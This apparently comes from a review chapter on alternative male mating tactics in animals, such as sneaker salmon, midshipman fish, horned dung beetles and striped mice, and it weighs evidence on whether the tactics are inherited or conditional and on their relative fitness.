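When food varies, a researcher would need about a thousand sons of each kind of father to reliably detect the difference between 69 and 63 per cent. With a smaller sample, the researcher could easily find no resemblance between fathers and sons and conclude that the tactics have no genetic basis.

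Fixed types and conditional tactics are therefore two ends of a scale. *The role of genetic diversity* places the ruff at the genetic end and *O. acuminatus* at the environmental end, and reports that most species with alternative tactics combine the two influences. But a species' position on the scale can change. In the example, the genetic share of the variation among the same beetles rises from one fifth to all of it when their food becomes uniform. The scale also doesn't show how a tactic is determined. A ruff's type comes from a supergene that changes his hormones and plumage, and nobody has found a body size at which an independent becomes a satellite.

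The environment can also change the proportion of fighters without any evolution. If a poor season lowers average size from 10 to 8 and the spread stays the same, *D* averages −1 and only about 33 per cent of males fight. If selection instead lowered the average threshold from 9 to 8 while average size remained at 10, about 81 per cent would fight. A field worker who only counted horned males could not tell whether size or the threshold had changed.

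### Breeding beetles for a different threshold

In *Artificial selection on horn length body size allometry* (1996), Emlen tested for inherited differences in the threshold by breeding one line of beetles from males with long horns for their size and another from males with short horns for their size. After seven generations, the threshold body size for growing horns was smaller in the first line than in the second, so the original beetles must have carried genes for different thresholds.

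This result is compatible with a heritability of 0.006 because the two experiments measured different things. The earlier one compared horn length, which depends mostly on how well a larva has eaten. The later one chose males by horn length relative to body size, which removes much of the effect of food and is therefore a closer measure of the threshold itself. The beetles are near the environmental end of the scale for horn length, but they have enough genetic variation for the threshold to evolve.

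Related species of *Onthophagus* also grow horns at different body sizes, as expected if thresholds have shifted over longer periods. Emlen and colleagues compared 31 species and found that lineages can lose the flexibility, leaving only one of the two forms. A threshold far above or below the sizes males reach would have this effect.

Selection can leave a good deal of variation in thresholds because a small error barely reduces a male's reproductive success. Such an error leads only males near the switchpoint to choose the wrong tactic, and there, as in the earlier example of fighting and sneaking, both tactics have almost equal payoffs.

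The two mites that seemed to have different arrangements may both have thresholds. Fighters of *Rhizoglyphus robini* father more fighters, which could happen because males inherit either a gene for fighting or a gene for a low threshold. Breeding records can't show which, but varying the larvae's food could, since only males with a threshold should change form. In *Sancassania berlesei*, crowding makes larvae less likely to become fighters, and Gross reports that body size also affects which form they take. These larvae apparently respond to two cues, and males could differ genetically in their response to either.

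### Salmon that mature before going to sea

Atlantic salmon hatch in rivers, and most males mature only after feeding at sea and returning as large fighters. Others mature while still small juveniles, called parr, and sneak into nests to fertilise eggs. A mature parr can weigh a hundredth or even a thousandth as much as a sea-going male. The faster-growing male salmon are the ones that mature early and sneak, whereas in beetles the males above the size threshold fight.

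In 2008 Piché, Hutchings and Blanchard crossed salmon from different populations and reared the young under common conditions. The populations differed in the growth rate at which males matured early, and hybrids fell between their parent populations, as would be expected if the thresholds were inherited.

Lepais and colleagues brought the experiment closer to nature. They fertilised the eggs of two females with sperm from both early-maturing and sea-going males, then released 1,200 young into an artificial channel with natural food and river temperatures. The young in its downstream reach grew faster and were on average 0.93 grams heavier by spring. The researchers caught the fish again in autumn, identified their parents from DNA and recorded which males had matured:

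| Mother | Father | Sons maturing early, upstream | Sons maturing early, downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Early-maturing parr | 75% | 92% |
| First | Sea-going male | 27% | 64% |
| Second | Early-maturing parr | 81% | 93% |
| Second | Sea-going male | 12% | 10% |

The father made a very large difference for the second mother's sons. The first mother's sons showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. Yet among the first mother's sons by the sea-going male, 64 per cent matured early in the reach where fish grew faster, compared with 27 per cent in the other reach. This family's estimated threshold was similar in both reaches, so more of the males seem to have grown past it where growth was faster.

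Sons of early-maturing fathers had much lower thresholds than their half-brothers but were not consistently heavier in spring, so they matured early mostly because they needed less growth to do so. An earlier study found instead that the young of mature parr grew faster and reached the threshold sooner. Both routes to early maturity may exist. One stretch of chromosome 19 affected both spring weight and early maturity, while a stretch of chromosome 25 affected the threshold but not weight.

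The region on chromosome 25 explained about 21 per cent of the variation in the threshold. It includes *vgll3*, a gene near markers that earlier studies had linked to the age at which sea-going salmon mature. This suggests that genes for sneaking may be genes for maturing sooner, whether in the river or at sea. The evidence for *vgll3* itself is weaker, because it lies within the broad region but outside the part with the strongest statistical support.

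Lepais and colleagues put the heritability of early maturation at 0.90, with a range of 0.67 to 1.00. That figure should not be applied to salmon in general, because it comes from only four families and the researchers deliberately chose sea-going fathers that were unlikely to have matured as parr. Fathers with such different histories would probably have very different thresholds. The fish also lived in two reaches of one channel, where growth probably varied less than it does across a river system. More uniform growth would make the genes' share larger, as in the example of beetles with uniform food. Lepais and colleagues mention a field study of wild salmon that found no genetic effect on early maturation.

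The best threshold may also depend on where a fish lives. Aubin-Horth and colleagues (2006) suggest that differences in how hard it is to migrate to sea help explain why male Atlantic salmon mature early at different sizes. Where the journey is harder, a smaller male might benefit from maturing early.

### Do the faster growers gain by sneaking?

Gross based his argument on another species, the Pacific coho salmon. A male coho either matures early as a "jack" and sneaks, or matures later as a "hooknose" and fights. Jacks come from the faster-growing juveniles, which Gross took to have the highest status. He reasoned that these juveniles would choose sneaking only if it gave them higher fitness than fighting, and concluded that jacks probably have higher average fitness than hooknoses.

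The conclusion follows if fast growth helps a male on both paths and each male takes the path on which he would father more young. It could fail if the fastest-growing juveniles did unusually badly at sea. The reasoning may also be circular, because Gross inferred the reproductive success of each path from the males' choices. Showing that males choose well would require separately measuring how many young they father.

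That measurement is hard to make in Atlantic salmon. Lepais and colleagues report that in the Nivelle, a river in south-western France, parr accounted for 25 to 56 per cent of male reproduction in one study and up to 87 per cent in another. An individual parr nevertheless had much lower success than an individual sea-going male. *Testes and brain gene expression* describes a trade-off between success and energy. A large male can dominate a female and father almost all her young, but he uses so much energy that few males return to breed again. A parr uses much less energy but may fertilise only a few eggs.

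As with bluegill, a comparison at the spawning ground also leaves out males that died before they could return to fight. Atlantic salmon males that mature early do so as parr, before the journey to sea, so a full count of their young would have to include any they father after returning.

One season's count may not show whether the two tactics are balanced, because the balance may shift from year to year. *Recruitment variation disrupts the stability of alternative life histories* (2018) links instability in the mix of male life histories to changes in the number of young fish joining a salmon population. In a year with many jacks and few hooknoses, either tactic might look unusually successful.

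Gross's claim about average fitness in coho is therefore still a reasonable inference rather than a measured result. There is better support for the claim that strong young males can steal fertilizations. Faster-growing males tend to mature early in coho and Atlantic salmon, and also in bluegill, where cuckolders are among the largest yearlings. A slow-growing salmon cannot mature early until it reaches its threshold, while a fast-growing one has the resources either to mature or to keep growing.

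Fast growth makes it possible for a male salmon to sneak, but his inherited threshold largely determines how much growth he needs before he does. In the downstream reach, where the young grew faster, only 10 per cent of the second mother's sons by a sea-going father matured early, compared with 93 per cent of her sons by an early-maturing parr.

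## Midshipman fish and striped mice: males that switch between honest and thieving tactics

Early-maturing salmon and hornless beetles are small males that steal from larger ones. The plainfin midshipman also has small males that rely on stealing, but its large males steal too when they have no nest. A male African striped mouse has no fixed type and can use three tactics in his lifetime.

The plainfin midshipman (*Porichthys notatus*) is a toadfish of the Pacific coast of North America. It lives in deep water and comes up in spring to breed under rocks on the shore. Type I males, or guarders, fight over the rocks and dig out nests beneath them. They sing to females by vibrating muscles attached to the swim bladder. A female lays one clutch a year on the underside of a rock, then leaves. The guarder courts more females and may look after eggs and young for up to four months.

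Type II males, or sneakers, neither sing nor guard nests. A sneaker slips into a nest while a female is spawning, or fans sperm in from the edge. Guarders can be seven times as heavy as sneakers, but sneakers have larger testes for their size.

Sneakers apparently never become guarders, even though guarders are older on average. Quindazzi, Townsend and colleagues (2025), in *Growth and age differences between two male alternative reproductive tactics*, counted growth rings in the ear bones of 371 adult fish and found that guarders averaged 7.0 years old and sneakers 3.4. But some sneakers were as old as eight, and the oldest were bigger than guarders aged three or four and still had a sneaker's large testes and weak singing muscles. Sneakers also refuse to hold a nest when researchers offer them an empty one and a female.

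### Guarders that steal

Biologists call a type I male a guarder even when he has no nest to guard. To see what such males do, Lee and Bass (2004), in *Does exaggerated morphology preclude plasticity to cuckoldry in the midshipman fish*, put eight guarders in a tank with only four shelters and added females one at a time. They did this 11 times, with 88 guarders in all. The three heaviest males in each tank never stole. Some of the five lighter ones stole when they had no nest, and sometimes took over a vacated shelter. A guarder can therefore switch from stealing to holding a nest and back.

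Lee and Bass also snorkelled off a beach in Washington State and caught the males they saw stealing. Of the 14 they caught, 11 were guarders and three were sneakers. The thieving guarders weighed between 42 and 120 grams, while guarders with nests ranged from 47 grams to over 300. The overlap suggests size affects a guarder's chances of holding a nest but doesn't determine his tactic.

A thieving guarder typically pushes his head into the nest, turns round, inserts his tail and releases sperm. The owner often bites him and chases him off, and rival thieves grunt as they displace one another. Heavier thieves spent more of their time close to the spawning pair, presumably because they were harder to push away. Sneakers benefit instead from being small. Lee and Bass (2006), in *Dimorphic male midshipman fish*, found that sneakers could stay near a nest longer than thieving guarders before the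 owner chased them. Thieving guarders seem to rely on force as much as stealth, and they can steal without misleading the owner.

Some gene activity in the brain varies with a male's behavior rather than his body type. *Vocal and Electric Fish* describes a study of the preoptic area, a region that helps control the fish's calls. Four genes were most active in courting guarders and less active in both types of thief. Two others were more active in both types of thief than in courting guarders.

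### Who fathered the missing young?

A male who guards a nest for months often guards other males' offspring. For *High degree of paternity loss in a species with alternative reproductive tactics* (2012), Cogliati, Neff and Balshine took DNA from 1,713 young in 47 nests on three beaches in British Columbia. On average, the guarding male had fathered only 52 per cent of the young in his nest. In most fishes whose young depend on a father's care, the figure is above 80 per cent. Some of the loss comes from takeovers, in which a male evicts a nest's owner and then guards the owner's young. When Cogliati and colleagues credited such young to the previous owner for their 2014 fitness estimate, nest owners accounted for 1,193 of the 1,713, or 70 per cent.

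To find out who fathered the rest, the team also needed DNA from the thieves. They had enough for one beach, where they had caught 78 guarders and four sneakers in 2010. The owners of eight nests there had lost 132 of 512 young to rivals. Other guarders had fathered 55 of these, and known sneakers had fathered 10. The team never caught the fathers of the remaining 67. Guarders were therefore responsible for 85 per cent of the theft that the team could assign.

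Cogliati and colleagues put these results into the Gross–Charnov formula, which compares each type's share of the males with its share of the young. They had caught 555 males over three years, of which 508 were guarders and 47, or about 8 per cent, were sneakers. Sneakers would thus do as well as guarders if they fathered about 8 per cent of all the young. Whether they do depends on the 67 young with unknown fathers:

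| Fathers of the 67 young | Sneakers' share of all young | Guarders' fitness ÷ sneakers' fitness | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sneakers | 18% | 0.44 | 0.29–0.61 |
| Guarders for 57, sneakers for 10 | 5% | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| All guarders | 2% | 4.5 | 2.1–9.4 |

The middle row assumes that guarders fathered 85 per cent of the unassigned young, the same share as among the assigned ones. Nest owners fathered 70 per cent of all young, and thieving guarders fathered 85 per cent of the remaining 30 per cent. Guarders therefore fathered about 95 per cent in total, and sneakers about 5 per cent. The published ratios are averages from 10,000 random resamplings of the data, so they are slightly higher than the raw counts give.

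The team also calculated that guarders do significantly worse than sneakers if they fathered 27 or fewer of the 67, and significantly better if they fathered 52 or more. Anywhere in between, the difference between the two types is not significant.

Cogliati and colleagues think the middle row is closest to the truth. They also argue that guarders do at least as well as sneakers. Known sneakers had fathered only two or three young in any batch, whereas a thieving guarder could father many more. The genetic analysis indicated 22 unknown fathers, four of which had six or more young in a batch. If those four were guarders, guarders fathered at least 35 of the 67, enough to rule out a significant advantage for sneakers.

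Both arguments rest on few fish. The known sneakers' record of two or three young comes from four batches. The 85 per cent depends heavily on two batches, which supplied 36 of the 55 young assigned to thieving guarders. In both, the nest's owner had fathered none of the young, so one of the fathers might have been an earlier owner and not a thief. Without those two batches, guarders' share of the assigned stolen young falls to 19 out of 29, or 66 per cent. That share would give guarders about 44 of the 67, which is in the range where neither type has a clear advantage.

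In the snorkelling study, 11 of the 14 thieves were guarders, which supports a high share for guarders, though the study counted males caught in the act, not fertilised eggs. Uncaught sneakers could have fathered many of the 67 young, but sneakers would then also be more than 8 per cent of males, and each would have a smaller share of the offspring. Guarders seem to do at least as well as sneakers, but the evidence that they do twice as well is weak.

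Survival is also uncertain, because the team counted adults rather than young males starting out on each path. They assumed this made little difference because an earlier study had found that guarders mature only about four months after sneakers. That study counted daily rings in the ear bones, which Quindazzi and colleagues point out are hard to read beyond about 100 days. In their own sample, the youngest sneakers were two years old and the youngest guarders three. Future guarders may therefore be more likely to die before they breed, which would lower their fitness. But guarders also live longer as adults, so each can be counted in more years. A count of adults would then overstate how many young males become guarders and understate each guarder's success, though nobody has measured either effect.

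### What happens if sneakers get all the blame

The team's preferred estimate is that sneakers are half as fit as guarders. Under the natural assumption that sneakers fathered all the young that nest owners lost, they would be about 8 per cent of the males and father 30 per cent of the young. Their fitness by the formula would then be nearly five times that of guarders.

Looking only for the offspring of known sneakers would produce the opposite error, because it can miss most of the theft when males that mainly use another tactic also steal. On the closely sampled beach, known sneakers fathered 2 per cent of the young, while nest owners lost 26 per cent to rivals of all kinds.

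How much guarding males lose to other guarders depends on the species. Cogliati and colleagues cite a bluegill study in which parental males lost only 1.8 per cent of paternity to other parentals. On the midshipman beach, guarders took at least 11 per cent of the young from other guarders' nests. The team suggests that theft is more worthwhile for midshipman guarders because nests are scarce and caring for young takes months.

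The breakdown by type of thief comes from a single beach, but nest owners elsewhere lose a similar share of paternity. Cogliati, Mistakidis and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing population level sexual selection in a species with alternative reproductive tactics*, found that guarding males fathered 52 per cent of the young in a northern population, where they made up 88 per cent of the males, and 58 per cent in California, where they made up 91 per cent. Neither difference between the populations was significant.

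### Crowding and the making of a sneaker

A sneaker keeps his type for life, but he may not inherit it. In a 1998 doctoral thesis, C. M. Foran reported that more males became sneakers when they grew up in crowded tanks than in uncrowded ones. This suggests that young males share a rule under which their type depends on crowding or on something that goes with it, such as food or contact with rivals. Another possibility is that crowding killed more future guarders, which could be ruled out only by knowing how many males of each type died.

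Sneakers don't appear to be stunted guarders. In the growth curves fitted by Quindazzi and colleagues, sneakers measure 6.9 centimetres at age one and guarders 6.3, and guarders overtake them shortly before age three. Bluegill cuckolders have a similar early lead. It isn't clear how this fits with Foran's result, since one might expect crowded fish to grow slowly. Quindazzi and colleagues still regard the question of whether the types are inherited or induced as open.

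If Foran's interpretation is right, conditions early in life determine which body type a midshipman male develops, and a guarder later holds a nest or steals fertilizations depending on what is available. This makes him more flexible than an independent ruff without a court, who roams but can't become a satellite.

### Striped mice: three tactics in one lifetime

Research on the African striped mouse (*Rhabdomys pumilio*) avoids some of the difficulties of the fish studies. Adults normally live through only one breeding season, so the number of pups a male fathers in a season is close to his lifetime total. *Relative fitness of alternative male reproductive tactics in a mammal* (Schradin and Lindholm, 2011) reported that males' reproductive success varies greatly between years.

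A territorial breeder lives with a group of females and defends the area around them. A roamer lives alone and visits females across a large range. A philopatric male stays in the group where he was born as an adult. Males can change tactics as they gain weight, and the same male may use all three. In 2005, the breeders averaged 56 grams, the roamers 44 and the philopatric males 39.

Schradin and Lindholm trapped and tracked the mice in a dry reserve in South Africa and used DNA to identify the pups' fathers. They chose three years with very different numbers of mice:

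| Year | Mice per hectare | Pups per territorial breeder | Pups per roamer | Pups per philopatric male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 19.0 | 6.42 (12 males) | 0.60 (15 males) | 0.06 (32 males) |
| 2007 | 6.5 | 9.80 (5 males) | 6.00 (8 males) | No such males |
| 2003 | 1.5 | No such males | 4.56 (18 males) | No such males |

In 2005 all the females lived in groups, and territorial breeders fathered more than ten times as many pups as roamers and about a hundred times as many as philopatrics. Only two of the 32 philopatrics fathered any.

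In 2007 some females lived in groups and others alone, and breeders and roamers did not differ significantly in how many pups they had. The sample included only 13 males, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. But the gap seems to have narrowed. In 2005, ten of the 12 breeders had more pups than the roamer with the most pups, while in 2007 only one of the five breeders did.

In 2003, after a severe drought, every female bred alone and every male roamed. Ten of the 18 males fathered no pups, while the most successful fathered 29 with ten females.

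### Was it the best of a bad job?

The 2005 figures clearly show that males that roamed or stayed at home had less reproductive success than breeders. It is harder to show that these tactics were the best available to the males that used them. A light male probably couldn't have become a breeder, because heavier males usually win fights over territory and each group had only one breeder.

He might have done better as a roamer, though, since roamers averaged about ten times as many pups as philopatrics. Low weight alone might not have held a new roamer back, because heavier males that year didn't have detectably more pups than lighter ones using the same tactic. Staying home could still have been the better choice if many males died soon after leaving, since the count of roamers might have missed them. A philopatric male might also gain by waiting, because a heavy one can move into a nearby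 group that has lost its breeder. The study did not measure either benefit.

Schradin and Lindholm expected success to rise with weight within each tactic, with the lines for breeders and roamers crossing at a switchpoint. In 2005 and 2007 they found no such rise and could not locate a switchpoint. They suggest that a male's success depends on whether he holds a group at all, so it jumps when he gains one. Weight did predict success in 2003, when all the males used the same tactic.

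The tactics also don't seem to run in families. Of the 14 sons of roamers that the team observed as adults, 13 became territorial breeders, as did seven of ten sons of breeders. These numbers are small, but individual males change tactics, which is by itself strong evidence against fixed types.

Schradin and Lindholm argue that all male striped mice follow one rule, which produces different tactics in different years. In the version they propose as a hypothesis, a male stays at home if he is lighter than average and other males defend all the females. He leaves if he is heavier than average, or if more females live alone than in groups. He joins a group as its breeder if no larger male defends it, and roams if all the females live alone.

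Under this rule, males can roam for different reasons. A roamer in 2005 had probably failed to get a group and was trying to mate with females that other males defended. In 2003 every male roamed, so there were no territorial breeders to steal from. "Best of a bad job" might describe roaming in 2005 but not in 2003.

Schradin and Lindholm call the 2007 results the closest fit yet to a mixed strategy, because the males were not fixed types and the two tactics brought similar success. But under the proposed rule, males respond to their surroundings rather than choosing at random, so a conditional strategy can explain the same result. Breeders and roamers weighed almost the same that year, at 58 and 55 grams, so neither group had an obvious competitive advantage.

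The study can't show that population density caused these changes, because it covered only one year at each density and other conditions changed too. For example, there were 2.7 males per female in 2005 but 0.7 in 2007.

### The neighbour as thief

Among striped mice, territorial breeders also steal the most paternity. *The nasty neighbour in the striped mouse (Rhabdomys pumilio) steals paternity* (Schradin, Schneider and Lindholm, 2010) analysed 101 pups from nine groups in 2005, a crowded year. The group's own breeder fathered 65 of them, breeders from neighbouring groups 21, roamers six, philopatric males two and unknown males seven.

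The breeders behave as if their neighbours were a greater threat than strangers. The team put each of 14 breeders in a neutral arena, once with a neighbouring breeder and once with a breeder from further away. They averaged 5.0 aggressive moves a minute against neighbours and 1.1 against strangers.

Females influence who fathers their pups, so "theft" doesn't quite describe all 36 cases. Breeders fathered about 80 per cent of the pups of older females in their groups, but only about 12 per cent of the pups of females that were themselves born that season. Captive females avoid mating with the male they grew up with, even if he isn't their father. When a breeder's own daughters mate with other males, he may lose nothing and could even benefit, because their pups are less likely to be inbred.

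Among the older females, too, neighbours fathered more of the pups than strangers did. Breeders therefore lose young to one another, though they are still the most successful males in a crowded year. Schradin and colleagues identified the fathers of 29 of the 36 pups that breeders lost, but they would have found the fathers of only eight if they had tested only roamers and philopatrics.

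## What the cases share and where they differ

The species in the table differ in what makes a male a thief, whether he can stop, and how he ranks among other males of his age. The striped mice are the only species for which researchers have counts of young close to a lifetime total.

| Species | What decides the tactic | Can it change? | Who steals | Fitness evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
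| Ruff | A supergene | No | Neither weak nor strong males in particular | Faeder males must do well above average | Nobody has counted faeders' young in the wild |
| Marine isopod | Probably one gene with three variants | No | Neither | Similar numbers of mates for all three morphs | Only 20 betas; lifespans in the wild unknown |
| Bluegill | Early growth and something inherited from the father | Sneakers become satellites but never parentals | Strong yearlings | Cuckolders do at least as well as parentals | Small errors in the shares reverse the result |
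| Dung beetles | Larval food and an inherited threshold | Horns no, behaviour yes | Weak males | Sneakers probably do worse | No measurement at the switchpoint |
| Rove beetle | Size and what a male stands to lose | Yes, within minutes | Weak males | Some mimics gain food or a mating | No averages for either tactic |
| Atlantic salmon | Growth and an inherited threshold | Early-maturing males may still go to sea | Mostly fast growers | Each parr fathers far fewer young than a sea-going male | Omits deaths at sea |
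| Midshipman | Perhaps crowding early in life; later, having a nest | Sneakers no, guarders yes | Small sneakers and large guarders | Guarders probably do at least as well | Many stolen young have unknown fathers |
| Striped mouse | Weight and how females are spread | Yes | Mostly heavy neighbours in a crowded year | Breeders far ahead when crowded | One year at each density |

Males pass as females in four of these species. Faeder ruffs and beta isopods inherit the disguise, bluegill cuckolders develop it as they grow, and small rove beetles use it for a few minutes at a time. Males can therefore acquire the tactic of deceiving a rival in different ways, and they don't have to be weak to use it. Taborsky and Brockmann describe male sticklebacks that court in bright colours and guard a nest. When such a male's nest is already full of eggs and a female spawns next door, he turns drab like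 a female and steals fertilisations from his neighbour.

### Counting the males without mates

Gross concluded in 1996 that most alternative tactics are conditional and that they differ in average success. Shuster and Wade argued in 2003 that males that steal matings often look less successful only because field workers leave territorial males without mates out of the average.

In a hypothetical population of 100 females and 100 males, 80 males are territorial and 20 are sneakers. Twenty territorial males get four mates each, the other 60 get none, and every sneaker gets one. Among males that mate, territorial males average four times as many mates as sneakers. When males without mates are included, the territorial average falls to 80 ÷ 80 = 1, the same as the sneaker average.

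Shuster gives a way to estimate how many males an observer has missed. Let *R* be the average number of mates for all males of a type and *H* the average for those that mate. The share that mates is then *R*/*H*, so the share without mates is

*p*₀ = 1 − *R*/*H*

For the territorial males, *R* is 1 and *H* is 4, which gives 75 per cent, or 60 of the 80. When *H* is 5, as in one African cichlid that Shuster cites, the share rises to 80 per cent. The estimate is only as accurate as the value of *R*. Field workers usually take *R* from the sex ratio, which works if each female has one mate and sneakers take few of the matings.

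The arithmetic is right, but adding the missing males does not necessarily close the gap. If only 30 territorial males had no mates, the 50 territorial males would average 1.6 mates, still well above the sneakers' average of 1. Researchers have to measure each species to find out whether sneakers do as well as territorial males.

Shuster compared 13 published studies of species with conditional tactics. Eight concluded that thieves make the best of a bad job, but none of those had counted the males without mates. The other five had identified or counted these males, and all five found equal success. A split this clean would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. However, four of the eight studied the same species of solitary bee, which makes the evidence a little weaker. If those four are counted as one, there are five studies on each side, and a clean split would arise by chance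 about once in 250 times.

That is good evidence that the method of counting affects the result. It doesn't show that the eight studies would have found equal success with better counts, because nobody has added the missing males to their data. Shuster also chose the 13 studies himself and did not present them as a complete list.

His best individual case is the tree frog *Hyla cinerea*. Over three years, H. Carl Gerhardt and colleagues recorded 466 callers and 57 satellites, the silent males that wait near a caller. Fifty callers (11 per cent) and seven satellites (12 per cent) mated. Because only seven satellites mated, their true mating rate could be anywhere from about half the callers' rate to about twice it.

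Striped mice are a counterexample. Schradin and Lindholm included males that fathered no pups, and in the crowded year breeders still averaged more than ten times as many pups as roamers. Shuster accepts that tactics can have unequal success but suspects such differences are temporary. The smaller gap in 2007 is consistent with that, but one year with 13 males is weak evidence.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers classify males that fail. An alpha isopod without females is still an alpha, because he has an alpha's body. A striped mouse that can't take over a group is a roamer or stays at home, so his failure lowers the average for one of those tactics. Suppose the 60 mateless males in the example gave up their territories and became sneakers, and all 80 sneakers shared the same 20 matings. Territorial males would average four mates and sneakers a quarter of one. The ratio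 would go from 1:1 to 16:1, although no male had gained or lost by being territorial. Shuster and Wade's correction is therefore easiest to apply when a male keeps one body form for life. When males can change tactic, researchers need each male's lifetime total as well as the average for each tactic.

### Tomkins and Hazel's criticism of both sides

In *The status of the conditional evolutionarily stable strategy*, Joseph Tomkins and Wade Hazel defended conditional strategies but found faults in both Gross's model and Shuster and Wade's attack on it. They favored the environmental threshold model, in which males inherit different switchpoints.

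Gross expected the two tactics to be equally successful at the switchpoint. Shuster reports that Tomkins and Hazel concluded that the average switchpoint that evolves will usually not be the point where the tactics do equally well. This result undercuts a test that Gross wanted.

An unreliable cue is one way this could happen. In the earlier model, fighting earns 2*s* and sneaking earns 0.3 + 0.5*s*, where *s* is a male's status, and the two are equal at 0.2. Suppose a young male can judge his future status only roughly. Of the males that judge it to be 0.2, a third actually reach a status of 0.1 and two thirds a status of 0.3, because strong males are more common. These males would average 0.47 by fighting and 0.42 by sneaking, so selection would favor fighting and move the switchpoint to a lower reading of the cue. A researcher who found unequal success among males at the switchpoint could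 then wrongly reject a conditional strategy.

Tomkins and Hazel disagreed with Shuster and Wade, arguing that a conditional strategy can persist whether or not its tactics have equal average success. Shuster answered with an example in which half of all contests take place in poor conditions for fighting and half in good ones. Sneaking has a success of 0.5 in both, while fighting has a success of 0.25 in poor conditions and 0.75 in good ones. If fighters and sneakers are equally common in both conditions, each tactic averages 0.5.

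But in that mixture half of the males are using the wrong tactic for their conditions, and Shuster expects selection to make such males rare. Once nearly all males sneak in poor conditions and fight in good ones, sneakers average 0.5 and fighters 0.75. The difference can last because males in poor conditions would average only 0.25 by fighting. Tomkins and Hazel have the better argument here. Shuster also relies on frequency dependence to even out the tactics' success, but in a conditional strategy it does so only at the switchpoint.

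Shuster and Wade had a stronger case when they objected to Gross's assumption that all males carry the same rule. Emlen's beetles and the salmon families both had inherited differences in threshold. Gross softened his position in a 1998 paper with Joe Repka.

### One continuum or several questions

Neff and Svensson went further in *Polyandry and alternative mating tactics* and proposed a model with both environmental and genetic effects, which places species along a continuum rather than in separate categories. Buzatto, Tomkins, Hazel and colleagues objected to Neff and Svensson's account of earlier theory, emphasising in *Comment about modelling conditional strategies* (2014) that biologists have modelled inherited variation in thresholds since at least 1990.

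The disagreement is therefore more about how to describe the theory, and who had already described it that way, than about whether genes and environment both matter. *Spatial structure could explain the maintenance of alternative reproductive tactics*, a study of tree crickets, also calls the division into genetic and conditional tactics controversial.

A continuum describes these tactics better than two categories do, but it still treats several differences as one. As Shuster reports, Michael Taborsky argued in 1998 that biologists should separate how a tactic arises, whether an individual can change it, and how selection maintains it, since any combination is possible. A gene largely sets a male swordtail's adult size, while food largely determines whether a dung beetle grows horns, so the two species belong near opposite ends of the continuum. Yet small males of both species have fixed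 bodies and flexible behaviour, and will court or guard a female when no larger male is present.

Researchers have also studied inherited variation in reversible behaviour much less than inherited variation in permanent body forms, according to *Behavioral plasticity and G × E of reproductive tactics in Nicrophorus vespilloides*, a study of burying beetles.

### Why equal success doesn't prove a fixed type

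If Shuster and Wade are right, conditional tactics usually have equal average success, as is expected of fixed types that only males express. The stronger their case against Gross, the less equal success helps to distinguish conditional tactics from fixed types.

In *Male reproductive tactics in house mice*, Darmis, Vezyrakis and Guenther (2025) followed 244 males in four large enclosures and recorded each month whether each male held a nest-box or roamed. Of the 199 males recorded more than once, 129 switched at least once, so roaming and holding a nest-box are not fixed types. Even so, the average number of offspring did not differ significantly between groups: 2.47 for males that always held a nest-box, 1.91 for those that always roamed and 2.45 for those that switched.

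The mouse study also shows how easily researchers can overstate the equality of tactics. Among the 104 males with complete records, 22 of the 61 constant roamers fathered young, as did 28 of the other 43. The number of offspring per successful father did not detectably depend on how much he had roamed. Constant roamers would therefore have had, on average, little more than half the reproductive success of the others. Darmis and colleagues describe mean fitness as equal, but their sample included only 19 males that always held a nest-box, so they could have missed a sizeable difference.

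Whether a tactic looks inferior also depends on whose success a researcher measures. In the bee *Centris pallida*, large males patrol and fight for emerging females, while small males hover nearby and are much less successful. A son's size depends on how much food his mother provides. Taborsky and Brockmann point out that what looks like the best of a bad job among sons may reflect their mothers' investment choices. If a small son needs half as much food as a large one and fathers half as many young, a mother does equally well by raising two small sons or one large one.

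### Stronger tests

Controlled crosses are the best way to test whether males inherit their type. Rearing relatives under different conditions is second best, though it is better than crosses for showing that a tactic is conditional. Changing how common the types are ranks third, because it tests what keeps them in the population and only indirectly how they arise. Comparisons of average success rank last.

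A cross that tests for definite ratios, as the ruff crosses did, gives stronger evidence that a tactic is inherited than a resemblance between fathers and sons does. In the salmon experiment, the second mother's sons, taken alone, could have been mistaken for inherited types. Only the first mother's sons showed the effect of growing conditions.

According to *The roles of genes and the environment in the expression and evolution* (2008), the result to look for in a rearing experiment is that siblings raised in different conditions take different tactics. This can rule out a type wholly fixed by genes, provided one kind of male didn't die more often. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong condition. The bluegill ponds may be an example.

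The change should also be one the animals might meet in nature. In the tree lizard *Urosaurus ornatus*, males have two colour forms that differ in territorial behaviour. Gross describes an experiment in which castration on the day of hatching made all the males develop into one form, and added testosterone made almost all develop into the other. The experiment shows how hormones early in life shape the body, but not whether a lizard's surroundings normally decide his form, because a large dose of hormone might override an inherited type.

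Gross also proposed a more demanding test of a conditional strategy. Researchers would first locate the switchpoint, then use it to predict which tactic males will adopt when an experiment changes their status or the payoffs. A correct prediction would be hard to explain by inherited types.

Side-blotched lizards (*Uta stansburiana*) provide one of the best tests of frequency dependence. Orange-throated males hold large territories and take matings from blue-throated neighbours. Yellow-throated males sneak matings with the females that orange males defend, while blue males guard their mates. Breeding experiments and gene mapping suggest that one genetic factor has a major effect on throat colour. Taborsky and Brockmann report that when researchers changed the proportions of the types in six populations, the common type lost fitness relative to its antagonist. No comparable experiment seems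 to exist for any species in the table.

Removing half the sneakers from a population could also help show whether the tactic is flexible. If other adults began sneaking within days, it would have to be, because inherited types could return to their earlier proportions only over generations. A slow recovery would be less informative, because it could mean either that the tactic is inherited or that it is fixed during development, as horns are in dung beetles.

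### Conditions that favour fixed or conditional tactics

A conditional strategy needs different tactics to work best in different circumstances, a cue that predicts those circumstances better than chance, and a small enough penalty for being flexible. Shuster's payoffs show how the last two requirements interact. A male that always fights averages 0.5, and so does one that always sneaks. A flexible male that judges his conditions correctly with probability *r* averages 0.375 + 0.25*r*, which is 0.5 if he guesses at random and 0.625 if he is always right. If flexibility lowers his average by 0.05, perhaps because he must delay his development, he must be right more than 70 per cent of the time to do better than an inflexible male.

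A dung beetle larva's final size is a good cue to which tactic will suit it, though it has less information about its future rivals. An adult striped mouse can respond directly to the males and females around him. Shuster attributes the isopods' fixed types to a lack of cues, but until someone measures the cues, this explanation is close to circular. For ruffs, too, nobody seems to have tested whether a young male could predict which tactic would suit him. Taborsky and Brockmann expect fixed tactics where conditions rarely change during a lifetime or change unpredictably, but they noted in 2010 that researchers had not yet examined these predictions.

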